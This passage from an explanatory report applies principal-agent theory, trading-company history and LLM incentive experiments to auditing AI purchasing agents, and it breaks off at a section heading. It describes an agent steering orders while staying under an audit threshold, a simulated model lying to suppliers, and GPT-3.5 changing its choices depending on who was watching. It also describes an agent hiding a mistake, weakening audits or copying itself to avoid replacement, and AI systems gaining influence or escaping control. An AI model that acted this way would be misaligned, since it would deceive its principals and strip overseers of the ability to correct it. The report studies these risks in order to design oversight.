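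K + D ≤ min[S, mK].

With these figures, D can be as high as $199,800 per project. A bank with a single loan would pose much the same problem as the borrower, because it could falsely report that the project went badly.

Now suppose the bank makes 100 such loans and the projects are independent. If it charges each borrower $1,312,500 but accepts $1 million after a bad result, it collects $125 million on average, with a standard deviation of $1.25 million. Its investors need $105 million, which the bank can pay unless at least 85 projects do badly. It expects only about 20 to do badly. The investors therefore don't need to see individual loans. They can threaten to close the bank if it pays them less than $105 million, and they will almost never have to do it. Diamond adds that the bank must earn enough profit to make monitoring worthwhile.

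*Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984), the original version of the theory, finds that diversification lowers the cost of incentives even when nobody has the usual reason to diversify, which is a dislike of risk.

A similar arrangement could work for purchasing agents. Suppose a company supervises agents for 100 firms and promises to pay for any spending more than three standard deviations above the expected total. At one firm with 100 orders, an agent could steer about 30 of them, or 30%, without passing that threshold. Across all 10,000 orders, the agents could steer about 300, or 3%. But the firms' results may not be independent, because the firms may all face the same rise in material prices or use the same faulty model.

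### Harm that disappears in the total

Pooling orders exposes frequent small steering but can hide one large loss. A single overpayment of $5,000 moves the total by five standard deviations among 100 orders, but by only half of one among 10,000. Some serious harm does not affect spending when it happens. If the agent buys a defective safety valve at the usual $1,000, the total looks normal until the valve fails. A 5% random audit would probably miss that purchase too, so the principal should inspect every safety-critical order.

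Good and bad conduct can also cancel out in a total. If the agent finds a bargain that saves $3,000, it can steer 30 other orders and still spend the expected amount for the month. The principal won't learn from the total that spending should have been $3,000 lower.

A total also does not show who bears the cost. Suppose the agent buys for five departments, each with 20 orders. It saves $50 an order for four of them and overcharges the fifth by $200 an order. The firm's total is unchanged, but the fifth department has paid $4,000 too much. A subtotal for that department would easily reveal the overcharge, since chance variation over 20 orders has a standard deviation of only about $447. But checking more subtotals produces more false alarms. With five departments and the same two-standard-deviation rule, at least one alarm goes off in about 11% of months in which the agent is honest.

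Harm to outsiders may never appear in the principal's accounts. For example, the final balances in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation did not show that GPT-6 Sol had lied to its suppliers and GPT-6 Astra had not. Someone had to read the models' messages to find out.

### When corrections hide mistakes

A summary of finished work may describe the combined performance of an agent and the people or software correcting it. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, uses the term "masking" for cases where corrections make an agent look more competent than it is. If r is the agent's success rate before correction and c is the share of mistakes that a checker catches and fixes, the success rate after correction is

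r + (1 − r)c.

In Azevedo's worked example, r is 66.7% and c is 70%, so 90% of the finished work is correct. The system appears 35% more competent than the agent alone.

For the purchasing agent, this would mean it proposes 33 bad orders out of 100 and a clerk corrects 23 of them. The monthly summary shows only the remaining ten. A principal who saw that summary might decide the agent no longer needed the clerk, and would then get 33 bad orders a month.

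Corrections also make a decline harder to notice. If the agent's own success rate fell from 67% to 50%, the rate after correction would fall only from 90% to 85%, which the principal could mistake for a month of bad luck.

Azevedo recommends recording results both before and after correction. The clerk could save each of the agent's proposals before changing it. That would still leave out mistakes the clerk missed, so the firm would need someone else to check a sample of the original proposals thoroughly. These checks would also show whether the clerk was becoming less careful.

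In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that relied only on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. These simulations share the theory's assumptions, so they test whether the calculations are consistent but don't measure how common masking is in real firms. The simulated agents also did not adapt to the checker, whereas a real provider might spend less on preventing mistakes if it knew the checker would fix most of them.

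### A total or a sample?

Suppose the principal has $150 a month to spend on reviews. It can audit each order with 5% probability, as before, or pay staff to check the agent's reported total against bank records and a price index. The table compares how likely each method is to detect steering. The alarm threshold for the total is again two standard deviations.

| Orders steered | Total, if its standard deviation is $1,000 | Total, if its standard deviation is $2,000 | Random audits |
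|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% (false alarm) | 2% (false alarm) | 0% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 16% | 7% | 40% |
| 20 | 50% | 16% | 64% |
| 30 | 84% | 31% | 79% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 69% | 92% |

The total detects steering better than the audits once the agent steers about 27 orders with the smaller standard deviation, or about 85 with the larger one. The total is also better at detecting a single overpayment of $5,000, because a 5% audit misses it 95% of the time. If the standard deviation is $1,000, the total detects it almost every time.

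The comparison also assumes that the provider does not adapt to the test. If the agent can track the running total, it can stop steering just before it triggers the alarm. With a standard deviation of $1,000, it could steer about 20 orders in an average month. Under random audits, no number of steered orders is safe, because each one has the same 5% chance of being audited.

An alarm from the total doesn't show which orders were steered, so the firm would still have to audit some orders before it could return goods or claim a forfeit.

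The principal can use both tests if software can draw the total directly from bank records at almost no cost. This would raise the chance of detecting 20 steered orders to 82%, if the total's standard deviation is $1,000. When the total looked suspicious, the principal could audit 20 more orders for $600. If the agent had steered 20 of the 100 orders, the extra audits would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one steered order.

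## How did trading companies keep distant agents honest?

A seventeenth-century merchant with an agent overseas had much the same problem as a firm that reviews its purchasing agent once a month, except that letters and accounts reached him months after the events they described. Some of these businesses left large archives, so historians can study the effects of bonds, pay and inspections when people had their own money at stake.

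### Furs from Hudson Bay

The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, bought furs from Indigenous hunters at a few posts on the coast of what is now northern Canada. A committee in London ran the company, and a manager called a factor ran each post. Factors' letters usually left with the supply ship in August or September, and the replies sailed from London the following May or June. A factor who broke the rules in October might not hear from London about it for almost two years.

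The main temptation for the Hudson's Bay Company's men was private trade, in which they bartered for furs on their own account and sent them home for sale. Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, argue that the company understood the problem and reduced it through employment contracts, control systems and the social life of its posts. Earlier historians had thought that slow communication made private trade impossible to control.

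The contracts put the men's wages at risk. *Covenant Servants* (Stephen, 2009) reprints the 1776 contract of John Agnew, a 19-year-old surgeon whom the company hired for three years at £40 a year. If he traded privately, he would lose all the wages the company owed him and have to pay another £80, plus any damages. If he drew no wages, he would have £120 at stake after one year and £200 after three. If he had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, £200 would deter him from private trade worth up to £20 to him. But the company held only the wages, and might have found it hard to collect the other £80 from a 19-year-old.

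Inspection was easiest when a man sent his furs to London to be sold, because they normally travelled on the company's ship. *Masters and Servants* (Stephen 2006) describes how the committee inspected private packages, read letters to men at the posts, and in 1682 arranged for three customs officers to board a returning ship. A firm that suspects an AI agent's provider of taking commissions could similarly insist on a right to inspect the provider's receipts, since the money must end up there.

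The company also relied on informers. In 1674 it learned of one man's private trade from the seaman who had helped him. An oath from 1718 required men to report anyone they knew to be trading privately, and in 1736 the committee offered informers two shillings and sixpence for every gallon of smuggled brandy they discovered. Brandy mattered because men could exchange it for furs. A purchasing agent has no shipmates to inform on it, but a supplier that lost an order because it refused to pay the agent a commission might be willing to report it.

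### Lawful income and better pay

From 1700 the company let its men trap animals themselves and keep half the proceeds. This was a large part of some men's income. Richard Staunton, the factor at Albany, received about £76 for his furs in 1725 on top of a £100 salary. But trapped furs looked the same as bought ones, so the scheme also let men who traded privately claim they had trapped the furs they bought. In 1721 the warehousekeeper at the York post was accused of taking the company's best furs and replacing them with the worst of his own.

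In 1770 the committee stopped paying officers for private trapping, raised their salaries and offered them commissions on the furs they sent home for the company. Andrew Graham, a company officer, estimated that factors' incomes would almost double. Humphrey Marten, the factor at Albany, then confessed that he had put aside 250 to 300 marten skins every year, many of which he had trapped himself. He wrote that he no longer needed the extra money and sent that year's skins to the committee.

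Marten learned of the new terms in a letter that also ordered him to search his post for a hidden box of furs. He returned his own skins along with those from the box. Higher pay may have made him honest, but he may instead have confessed because he expected the committee to find out anyway, so his case is not clear evidence that higher pay works.

Recruitment is similarly hard to judge. The company increasingly hired men from the Orkney Islands, off northern Scotland. Carlos and Nicholas suggest that this may have reduced tension in its crowded posts, but they also note that wars with France had made men harder to find in London. Contracts usually lasted three to five years, partly to save on transport and partly because a man could negotiate higher wages only when his contract ended.

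### Did the company control its factors?

The company punished junior men more readily than senior ones. Between 1727 and 1729, four labourers were sent home from York for private trade, but Stephen names six factors whose private trade the committee overlooked. One was George Geyer, who commanded Port Nelson when the French had taken the company's posts to the south. Returning men accused him of hiding a large quantity of beaver to ship home for himself. The committee told him that it had "overlook't all", gave him a three-year contract, and paid him bonuses of £100 in 1690, 1691 and 1692.

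The committee had reason to be lenient, because losing an experienced commander in wartime might have cost it far more than some beaver skins. But the threat of dismissal was weakest against the people with the most authority. A firm that can't quickly replace its AI purchasing agent would also struggle to make that threat credible, because the agent's provider would know how hard it was to replace.

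In *Managing the Manager*, Carlos and Nicholas (1993) used company records to build and calibrate a model of the relationship between the company and its managers. They concluded that agency problems were a real possibility but that the company had control of its managers. Marten's confession doesn't disprove this, because a company can tolerate some theft and still make a profit. But a model based on company records can't directly measure furs that were never recorded.

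Carlos and Nicholas also claimed more broadly that large trading companies had lower costs than individual merchants. Jones and Ville (1996), in *Efficient Transactors or Rent-Seeking Monopolists?*, reply that no specific evidence supports this. Their objection matters here because the Hudson's Bay Company could have survived even if its controls cost more than they saved. Its royal charter gave it exclusive trading rights, so it had little lawful English competition.

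### Private trade as something to lose

The East India Company, founded in 1600, at first banned private trade and gave its overseas agents a share of the profits instead, but many traded privately anyway. In 1620 its council at Surat, in western India, warned London that without some toleration of private trade, "none but desperate men will sail our ships." By the eighteenth century the company had lifted most of the restrictions.

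Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that private trade and the threat of dismissal made the contracts work. Employees used the company's resources for their own trade, so a man who was dismissed also lost much of what made that trade possible. She finds that salaries and the bonds employees signed before starting work served little purpose.

An example with invented figures shows why a bond could matter so little. Suppose a man earns a salary of £40 a year and another £300 from private trade, could earn £60 a year in England, and expects to stay for nine more years. Dismissal would cost him £280 a year, or £2,520 over the nine years. If the company had a one-in-five chance of catching him, the threat of dismissal would deter him from stealing up to £504. With the same chance of being caught, a £500 bond would deter only £100 of theft. Without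 private trade, dismissal would be no threat, because he would earn £20 a year more in England.

The company could also adjust this reward. Stephen reports that the economists Anderson, McCormick and Tollison argued that the company allocated capital and private cargo space according to performance. A man who worked hard for the company could therefore ship more goods of his own. This partly addressed the problem Holmström and Milgrom describe, in which an agent neglects one task because another pays better.

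The arrangement depended on private trade being profitable, because the right to trade was worth little to a man who was losing money by it. After the 1750s, some men whose own ventures had failed cheated the company to hide their debts, or turned to smuggling and even piracy.

Allowing private trade also depended on there being enough trade for both the company and its agents. In Hudson Bay, a fur that an agent bought for himself was often one the company could have bought. The Royal African Company, which traded in West Africa, allowed limited private trade until 1680 and then offered higher pay instead. Its chief agent's pay rose from £400 a year to £1,100, plus a £200 bonus after three years. But its agents could find work with other traders along the coast, so they had less to fear from dismissal.

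A firm with a purchasing agent could copy the East India Company by giving the provider a privilege that costs the firm little, such as the right to use the firm's negotiated discounts when buying for other customers. The provider would lose the privilege if an audit found steering. Letting the provider keep commissions would be a poor substitute because they come at the firm's expense.

### A reputation among many employers

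In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) argues that the Maghribi traders of the eleventh century made dismissal a greater loss for their agents by sharing information about them. The traders were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean, and their letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Cairo. In Greif's account, they formed a "coalition" whose members hired one another as agents abroad and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a fellow member.

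Such a boycott lowers the pay needed to keep an agent honest. Suppose an agent could steal 100 dinars on any voyage and always expects to make about ten more. If a dismissed agent can find a new merchant after missing one voyage, each voyage must pay him about 100 dinars more than other work would. If no merchant in the group will hire him again, about 10 dinars more is enough.

Edwards and Ogilvie dispute that the coalition existed. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), they argue that none of Greif's examples shows such a coalition, that the Maghribis also did business with outsiders, and that they used formal legal mechanisms to enforce contracts. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that many of Edwards and Ogilvie's examples came from legal actions unrelated to trade. He also analysed the surviving documents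 quantitatively and concluded that the case for shared reputation was stronger than he had first thought.

The two sides later came somewhat closer. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in the published version of their article, accept that some of the Maghribi traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts informally. They maintain that this worked alongside the courts, much as it did among European merchants. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, accepts that courts and reputation both matter in general, but argues that shared reputation was particularly important among the Maghribis. He argues that the legal system and each merchant's own dealings with an agent mattered more among the merchants of Genoa.

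An effective threat of boycott would rarely have to be carried out, so a shortage of clear examples could mean either that agents feared a boycott or that nobody had organised one. It would be unwise to cite the Maghribis as proof that shared reputation can replace contracts and courts, though even critics of that account accept that reputation played some role.

Shared reputation also protects customers less when an agent can cheat them all at once. In the earlier example, the customer had to pay the provider a premium of about $559 a month to replace the $5,030 bond. Suppose the provider has ten such customers, and all ten leave if any of them finds steering. A premium of about $56 from each would then deter it from steering one customer's orders. But if it steers every order for all ten in the same month, it earns $50,000 before the reviews, and each customer would have to pay about $556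 to deter that. A medieval agent on a voyage had fewer chances to cheat everyone in the same month.

### Who could find out, and how late

| | What the agent could lose | Who could detect misconduct | How long the news took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson's Bay Company | Unpaid wages, a penalty and the job | Shipmates, colleagues and inspectors | Up to about a year to reach London |
| East India Company | The job and the private trade that went with it | Colleagues, and directors who compared results | Many months by sea |
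| Maghribi traders, in Greif's account | Work for any merchant in the group | Other traders, who exchanged letters | Weeks or months by letter |

In each case, much of the information came from people near the agent. The East India Company wrote a duty to inform into its bonds. *Civil Service in India, Under The East India Company* reproduces an early form that requires the signatory to report what he knows of any secret private trade that might damage the company.

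Delay alone weakens a penalty only modestly. To someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, losing £121 in two years is as bad as losing £100 today. Delay does more harm by giving the agent time to repeat the offence or leave with the proceeds. The Hudson's Bay Company could limit the risk of a man leaving by holding his wages in London until his ship returned. Agents still had time to repeat an offence, and Marten put skins aside for years.

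### What the records cannot separate

None of these employers changed one instrument while keeping the others fixed, so it is hard to isolate the effect of each. The Royal African Company used oaths, inspections, substantial bonds and rewards for good conduct, as the Hudson's Bay Company did, but it had effectively stopped trading by the 1720s. This doesn't show that the instruments failed, because the company lost its monopoly in 1698, its coast had many more places to trade in secret, and its agents had other potential employers. Hejeebu's finding about bonds is limited in a similar way, because bonds may do little when an agent already stands to lose a fortune in private trade, yet be useful to a principal that has nothing so valuable to take away.

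Archives are also a poor guide to how much misconduct there was. If no private trade was recorded in a given year, there may have been none, or everybody may have hidden it well. Most of the surviving journals from the Hudson's Bay Company's posts date from after 1715, so historians would find more cases in the later period even if the men were no less honest than before.

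## Do these incentives work on AI agents?

A factor on Hudson Bay wanted his wages, so the threat of losing them could change what he did. With an AI agent, the model makes the choices and the provider gets the money. A bond or payment could still change the agent's conduct in three ways:

- The model responds when it acts. It has read that a steered order could cost $1,000, so it picks the honest supplier.
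- Training shapes the model's conduct. The provider trains it on simulated purchases in which steering lowers its score, and afterwards it steers less, whether or not anyone mentions a bond.
- The provider responds. It expects to lose money, so it rewrites the agent's instructions, replaces the model or restricts what the agent can do.

To show that a model responds to incentives when it acts, an experimenter has to change only the stakes. With a $50 commission and 5% audits, a model that behaves as the theory predicts would steer under a $500 forfeit, which costs $25 on average, but not under a $2,000 forfeit, which costs $100 on average. It would also stop steering if the forfeit stayed at $500 and the audit rate rose to 20%. A model that became more honest whenever its prompt mentioned a penalty, whatever the size, would be responding to the wording rather than the expected loss.

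To show that training works, the provider would have to test the model on suppliers and commissions that were not in its training. The small program that Sreenivas and Larson trained learned to follow simulated profits, so such training can work in simple settings. Unlike its customers, the provider can penalise every steered order, because it creates the simulated purchases. If it penalised only the orders that a realistic audit would catch, the model might learn to avoid audits instead.

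A provider can respond to a bond even if the model doesn't know the bond exists. Suppose a model favours one marketplace for reasons nobody understands, and sends three orders a month to a worse supplier for each of 1,000 customers. With 5% audits and a $1,000 forfeit, the provider loses $150,000 a month on average, so it has good reason to find the cause. The best evidence would come from assigning bonds to some customers at random and comparing how often the agent steers orders with and without a bond. Comparing providers that post bonds with those that don't could mislead, because honest providers may be more willing to post them.

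### Promising a model a reward

Most of the experiments test the first of these possibilities by making promises to the models. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting zeros in a table. They promised a $0.50 bonus for each correct answer in some prompts and stated that there was no bonus in others. The models were right 68.6% of the time with the promise and 68.1% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Each condition produced 3,680 answers, so the experiment would probably have detected a gain of three or four percentage points.

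A language model can reason for longer, write a fuller answer or check its work, and its prompt can influence all of these. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a model has no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed computation. Their tasks also left little room for more effort to improve the results. Models already scored at least 90% on four of the eight tasks, and failures on some of the others came partly from misreading images.

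In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested models on open-ended writing, where more care could improve the result. They first asked seven models to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used each model's choices to rank the outcomes. The rankings correctly predicted about 94% of choices that had not been used to make them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman told them that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Other models judged the texts in pairs without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

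| Prompts compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well, or does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises to fund a harmful cause, or names no cause | 40.5% |

A result of 50% would mean no difference. The models therefore could write better when the prompt urged them to, but offering a prize they had consistently chosen over others did not improve their writing. Because urging worked, the prize's failure can't be explained by tasks too easy to improve on or judges unable to tell good work from bad.

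The promised consequence changed the quality of the work only for harmful causes. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and they excluded refusals from the comparison. This hints that training can make a model sensitive to particular consequences, even if the model has no general tendency to work harder for what it prefers. A developer might be able to train a similar sensitivity in order to steer a model.

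Promised rewards may affect which task a model chooses more than how well it does the task. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Promising $1,000 for a task raised the models' reported motivation and made them much more likely to choose that task, but it did not reliably improve their work. Telling a model that a task was pointless reliably made its work worse and its answers shorter.

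Models also did better work on tasks they reported more motivation for, but this is weak evidence that motivation improved the work. They gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining code and low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion, which they would do badly however motivated they were.

The effect on choice is the more worrying result for a principal, because a supplier could send a purchasing agent a message promising it a reward for placing an order. The finding does not show that a current agent would accept, but tests of purchasing agents should include such offers.

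No model in these experiments received anything. A model that ignores a promise of $0.50 may not care about money, or may have no reason to believe the promise. Researchers would get better evidence by giving an agent an account it could spend from, keeping their promises over many tasks, and varying both the forfeit and the chance of an audit. These three experiments did none of that, and in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulations, making money was the task, not payment for doing something else.

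### A shopping agent that knew who would see its reasons

An older experiment, reported in *Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), varied what other people would see. In 960 trials, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 shopped for a customer. In half of them, the customer wanted an electric car, and the prompt told the model to act in the customer's interests but also to be deeply committed to the profits of Shell Oil. The model could buy a Tesla for $40,000 or a petrol Porsche for $50,000. It had to explain its choice, and the prompt stated who would read the explanation.

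GPT-3.5 bought the Porsche in 62% to 77% of trials when Shell would read the explanation, and in at most 9% when Shell would not. GPT-4 bought the Porsche almost every time, regardless of who would read the explanation. In the other half of the trials, which served as a control, a customer asked for a Nazi propaganda film but would accept a romantic comedy, and both models always chose the comedy.

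Phelps and Ranson took GPT-3.5's behaviour as a sign that transparency could influence models, and left incentives for later work. The model faced no penalty if Shell disapproved, so the result shows only that it was sensitive to a sentence about who was watching. The result is also fragile, because only 18 of 30 trials in one condition produced a usable choice, and the newer model showed hardly any of the effect.

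GPT-4's consistency matters more for a bond. It followed the instructions that favoured Shell even when Shell would not see its reasons. If a provider had written similar instructions favouring a supplier, watching the model would not have changed its behaviour much, but a large enough penalty would have, by making the provider delete the instructions.

### More resources or more motivation?

In the preprint *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (November 2026), Su argues that an agent which keeps its memory and account for months needs something like an employment contract. In this framework, the principal must be able to set an incentive and the agent must be able to observe it. The incentive must also depend on verified results and change what the agent can do or receive. A promise in a prompt does not meet these conditions, but a larger computing budget earned through good work would.

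Su tested the difference with 60 tasks in four groups: scheduling, adding up tables, answering questions from documents, and planning. Each task ran under four conditions, for 240 runs. Half of the prompts warned that the agent's "bonus and continued employment" depended on success and, independently, half of the runs had more resources.

| | Standard resources | More resources |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, all tasks | 54 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
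| Bonus and employment wording, all tasks | 52 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Neutral wording, scheduling only | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Bonus and employment wording, scheduling only | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The wording had no detectable effect (p = 0.62, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 62% of the time). But the models solved at least 44 of the 45 tasks outside scheduling in every condition, so the wording could help noticeably only with scheduling, where the comparison is nine successes against eight. If the warning had prevented a third of the failures, this experiment could easily have missed the effect. The larger study by Belotti and colleagues is better evidence that such promises do little.

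The resources raised success on the scheduling tasks from 60% to 100% under neutral wording. Su's abstract gives a p-value of 0.008 for that rise, but that value is from a different comparison, which covers all 60 tasks under the bonus wording. The p-value for all 60 tasks under neutral wording is 0.032.

A larger model and a second attempt could explain the improvement without any effect from motivation. The scheduling tasks went to Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 3,000 tokens for reasoning instead of 1,200. A program also checked the answer and, if it was wrong, gave the model feedback and another attempt. If the second attempt had the same 60% chance of success as the first, two attempts would solve 84% of the tasks even without a better model. If the larger model solved 90% at each attempt, two attempts would solve 99%.

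The arrangement also fails to meet Su's own criterion for an incentive. Su assigned some tasks a higher value and used the larger model for those, regardless of how well the agent had done before, and allowed a second attempt when the first answer was wrong. An agent that failed lost nothing and got more computing. To test an incentive, Su would have had to make the resources for next week's tasks depend on this week's results, and then see whether this week's results improved.

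Su estimates that the extra resources also multiplied the cost by 4.8, assuming that a token from the larger model costs four times as much. At that price, they pay for themselves only if the standard arrangement succeeds less than about 21% of the time (1 divided by 4.8). The value per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62.

Su also reports a simulation of 3,000 tasks in which the full contract, with reviews, promotions and bonuses, raised the value delivered per unit of cost from 7.09 to 16.67. The simulation used a formula instead of a language model to determine how hard the agent worked. The formula included a direct reward for effort that only the agent under the full contract received. That reward alone would produce an effort level of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than half of the 0.56 that this agent reached. Agents under the other contracts made almost no effort. The simulation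 calculates the results of such a contract on the assumption that agents respond to it, so it isn't evidence that they do.

### Does a longer relationship make an agent more careful?

A central claim in Su's theory is that an agent with a future will work more carefully than one that the principal might reset at any time. In the model, the agent earns a bonus for each verified success. After one verified failure, the principal stops paying bonuses forever. Let u_H be the agent's net income per period from careful work and u_L its net income from careless work, which is higher because care is costly. Let δ be the weight the agent gives to income one period later, from 0 for none to almost 1. Su concludes that careful work pays if

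u_H/(1 − δ) ≥ u_L, which is the same as δ ≥ (u_L − u_H)/u_L.

The left side of the first inequality is the value of earning u_H in every period, and the right side is u_L, earned only once. The proof therefore in effect assumes that a careful agent never fails and a careless one always does. But the principal sees only results, so a careful agent will sometimes lose its bonuses through bad luck, and a careless one will sometimes succeed and keep them.

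To correct this, let p_H and p_L be the chances of success with careful and careless work, and suppose the principal checks every result. A careful agent keeps its bonuses into the next period only with probability p_H, so its position is worth

V = u_H/(1 − δp_H).

If it is careless for one period, it gets u_L + δp_L V. Careful work is at least as good only if

δ ≥ (u_L − u_H)/(p_H u_L − p_L u_H).

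Suppose the bonus is $100, careful work succeeds 90% of the time and costs the agent $50, and careless work succeeds 60% of the time and costs nothing. Then u_H is $40 and u_L is $60. By Su's formula, the agent works carefully if δ is at least 0.33. The corrected threshold is 0.67, so the agent has to care about the next period twice as much as Su's formula implies.

The error can also make an impossible contract look workable. If careful work succeeds only 70% of the time and costs $30, u_H and u_L are still $40 and $60, and Su's threshold is still 0.33. The corrected threshold is 1.11, which no agent can meet. Careful and careless work produce such similar results that a careful agent is almost as likely to lose future bonuses as a careless one. Partners who judge each other on noisy results face the same problem.

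In Su's model, a large enough bonus makes high effort worthwhile even for an agent with no future, although Su writes that no bonus can sustain it. In the first example, care costs $50 and raises the chance of a bonus by 30 percentage points, so a bonus of $167 would make care worthwhile even if the agent expected to stop work tomorrow.

The prospect of future income can still encourage care when the bonus is smaller. For a language model, this depends on whether the model acts as though the future matters. Su's experiment did not test this, because it used separate tasks with no future income at stake. In the simulation, removing the long-term relationship changed the value delivered per unit of cost by only 0.1%. Su explains that the bonuses were already large enough without it, and names a test with weaker checks and smaller bonuses as the most important follow-up.

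### What could a model lose?

An AI agent does not own money, but its principal can take other things away from it. Su proposes a computing budget and five levels of permission. At the lowest level, the agent can only read files. It can then earn the right to draft documents, send messages and run code, and at the highest level it can spend money or delete data if the principal approves each action. The agent moves up after verified good work and down after a verified incident.

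Losing permissions limits the harm an agent can do, whether or not the threat of losing them affects its behavior. If the principal cuts a purchasing agent's allowance from 100 orders to 32, the agent can steer at most 32 orders, so a fall in steering after the cut does not show that the threat deterred it. Evidence of deterrence would have to come from comparing, before any cut, agents that could lose their permissions with agents that could not.

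Erasing an agent's memory is an odd penalty because it removes the record that would let the model connect the penalty with what it did. The principal also loses whatever the agent had learned about suppliers. A model without memory between tasks can take its history into account only if someone puts that history into its prompt. Su's design adds a short record of the agent's budget, permissions and length of service to the prompt.

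Su worries most about continued use as a reward, because an agent that values it has a reason to resist replacement. Suppose keeping the contract is worth as much to the model as the $5,030 bond in the purchasing example. The model then discovers that it accidentally paid the wrong supplier, and expects the principal to end the contract if it reports the mistake. A random audit has a 95% chance of missing that order, so hiding the mistake has an expected value of about $4,779. An agent with access to its own logs or backups might also be able to make the audit less likely to catch the mistake, or copy itself elsewhere.

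Su would keep permissions low at first, check results without relying on the agent's account of them, and let the principal reset the agent without negotiating. These safeguards are sensible, but they limit what the agent can do and work against the motive the contract has created. A reset is also only as reliable as the principal's control over the system the agent runs on.

A principal could avoid giving agents a motive to hide mistakes by replacing them on fixed dates, however well they had done, but then the threat of replacement would not encourage good work either. A bond can avoid this problem because the provider can lose money while the agent stays in use. The provider also has a motive to hide mistakes, but the contract can reduce it by charging less for mistakes the provider reports.

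### Agents more capable than their principals

This theory comes from relationships between people, and economists and AI researchers disagree about how far it extends to AI systems that are more capable than the people they work for. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) examines a dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of what they can't. In this future, training also produces systems that seek influence, which might eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

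Hanson read this as a prediction that AI agents would extract enormous rents, leaving people much worse off than if they had never delegated. Nothing in the large literature on agency problems suggested losses on that scale. He argued that anyone who expected AI to be so different had to make the case for it.

Christiano replied that his scenario does not need unusually large rents. People could become richer in absolute terms by using AI agents, while the agents' share of wealth and influence grew. He compared this to China's rise, which makes Americans better off unless it leads to conflict. The great loss would come later, if AI systems used their influence against people.

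The purchasing example shows how both could be right about the theory. A provider that could not lose money earned a rent of $3,000 a month for honest work. If an AI system could keep that rent itself on 1,000 such contracts for ten years, it would collect $360 million, although each customer would have paid only the ordinary price of keeping an agent honest. Agency theory can predict the $3,000 rent, but not what the system would do with $360 million. At present, the money goes to the provider, and Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems could become rich only through rents that their owners failed to collect.

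Carlier and Davidson therefore think the size of these rents is worth studying. Rents tend to be larger when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and smaller when agents compete for the work. A deposit can eliminate them, as the $3,000 deposit did in the purchasing example.

There is much less research on agents that are cleverer than their principals. Carlier and Davidson searched the literature and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes.

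Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, gave the example of a principal who rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide. She thinks it can do so only by capturing the gas, but it finds a chemical reaction that would reduce the gas and also kill everyone. The reward then encourages the system to use that reaction. Garrett added that economists pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so obvious, and that this does not mean they cannot happen.

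The bond in the purchasing example covers orders that the agent steers to earn a commission. But the agent might instead sign the firm up to a five-year supply contract, which nobody had thought to forbid. The principal could then lose more than the $10,000 calculated as the maximum, and any bond based on that figure would be the wrong size. A limit on spending or contract length could help even if the principal had not foreseen the particular action.

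Hanson was not persuaded by this criticism. He replied that employers are also unaware of much that their employees could do, and that if models ignoring this missed a large part of real agency problems, economists would have an opportunity to build better ones. He added that any theory can be criticised for depending on its assumptions. This is a fair defence of using agency theory for purchasing agents, whose possible misdeeds resemble those of human buyers. It is less convincing for a system that can do things no employee could, because experience with employees is a poor guide to what the principal has missed.

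Agency theory also usually assumes that courts will enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected that courts and governments might not be able to hold very advanced AI to an agreement. Carlier and Davidson accept this for the most pessimistic scenarios, but argue that in others people would soon notice that they could not enforce contracts with AI systems and would stop using those systems. That may be too optimistic when the principal reads only a monthly summary, since the principal could keep using an agent for a long time before noticing anything wrong.

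Repeated dealings can replace courts when both sides want the relationship to continue, as in Su's theory. Carlier and Davidson doubt that repeated dealings would restrain an AI system too powerful for the police or the army to control, because it could copy itself or cooperate with other AI systems and would have little need for its human principal. They raise a similar doubt about theories of delegation, which identify the best limits to place on an agent but assume that the limits will hold.

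A purchasing agent in 2026 is far from that extreme. The firm's contract is with the provider, which a court can order to pay, so nobody has to enforce an agreement against the model. But the money can improve the agent's conduct only while the provider can change the agent or shut it down.

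## Who answers when one agent acts in many places?

A firm that has one contract with one provider at least knows whom to ask for its money. But a provider can run copies of the same agent for 1,000 firms, pledge the same deposit to several of them, and pass parts of the work to other companies' agents. Each firm still sees only its own monthly summary, and some of the people the agent harms get no information.

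### One fault, a thousand customers

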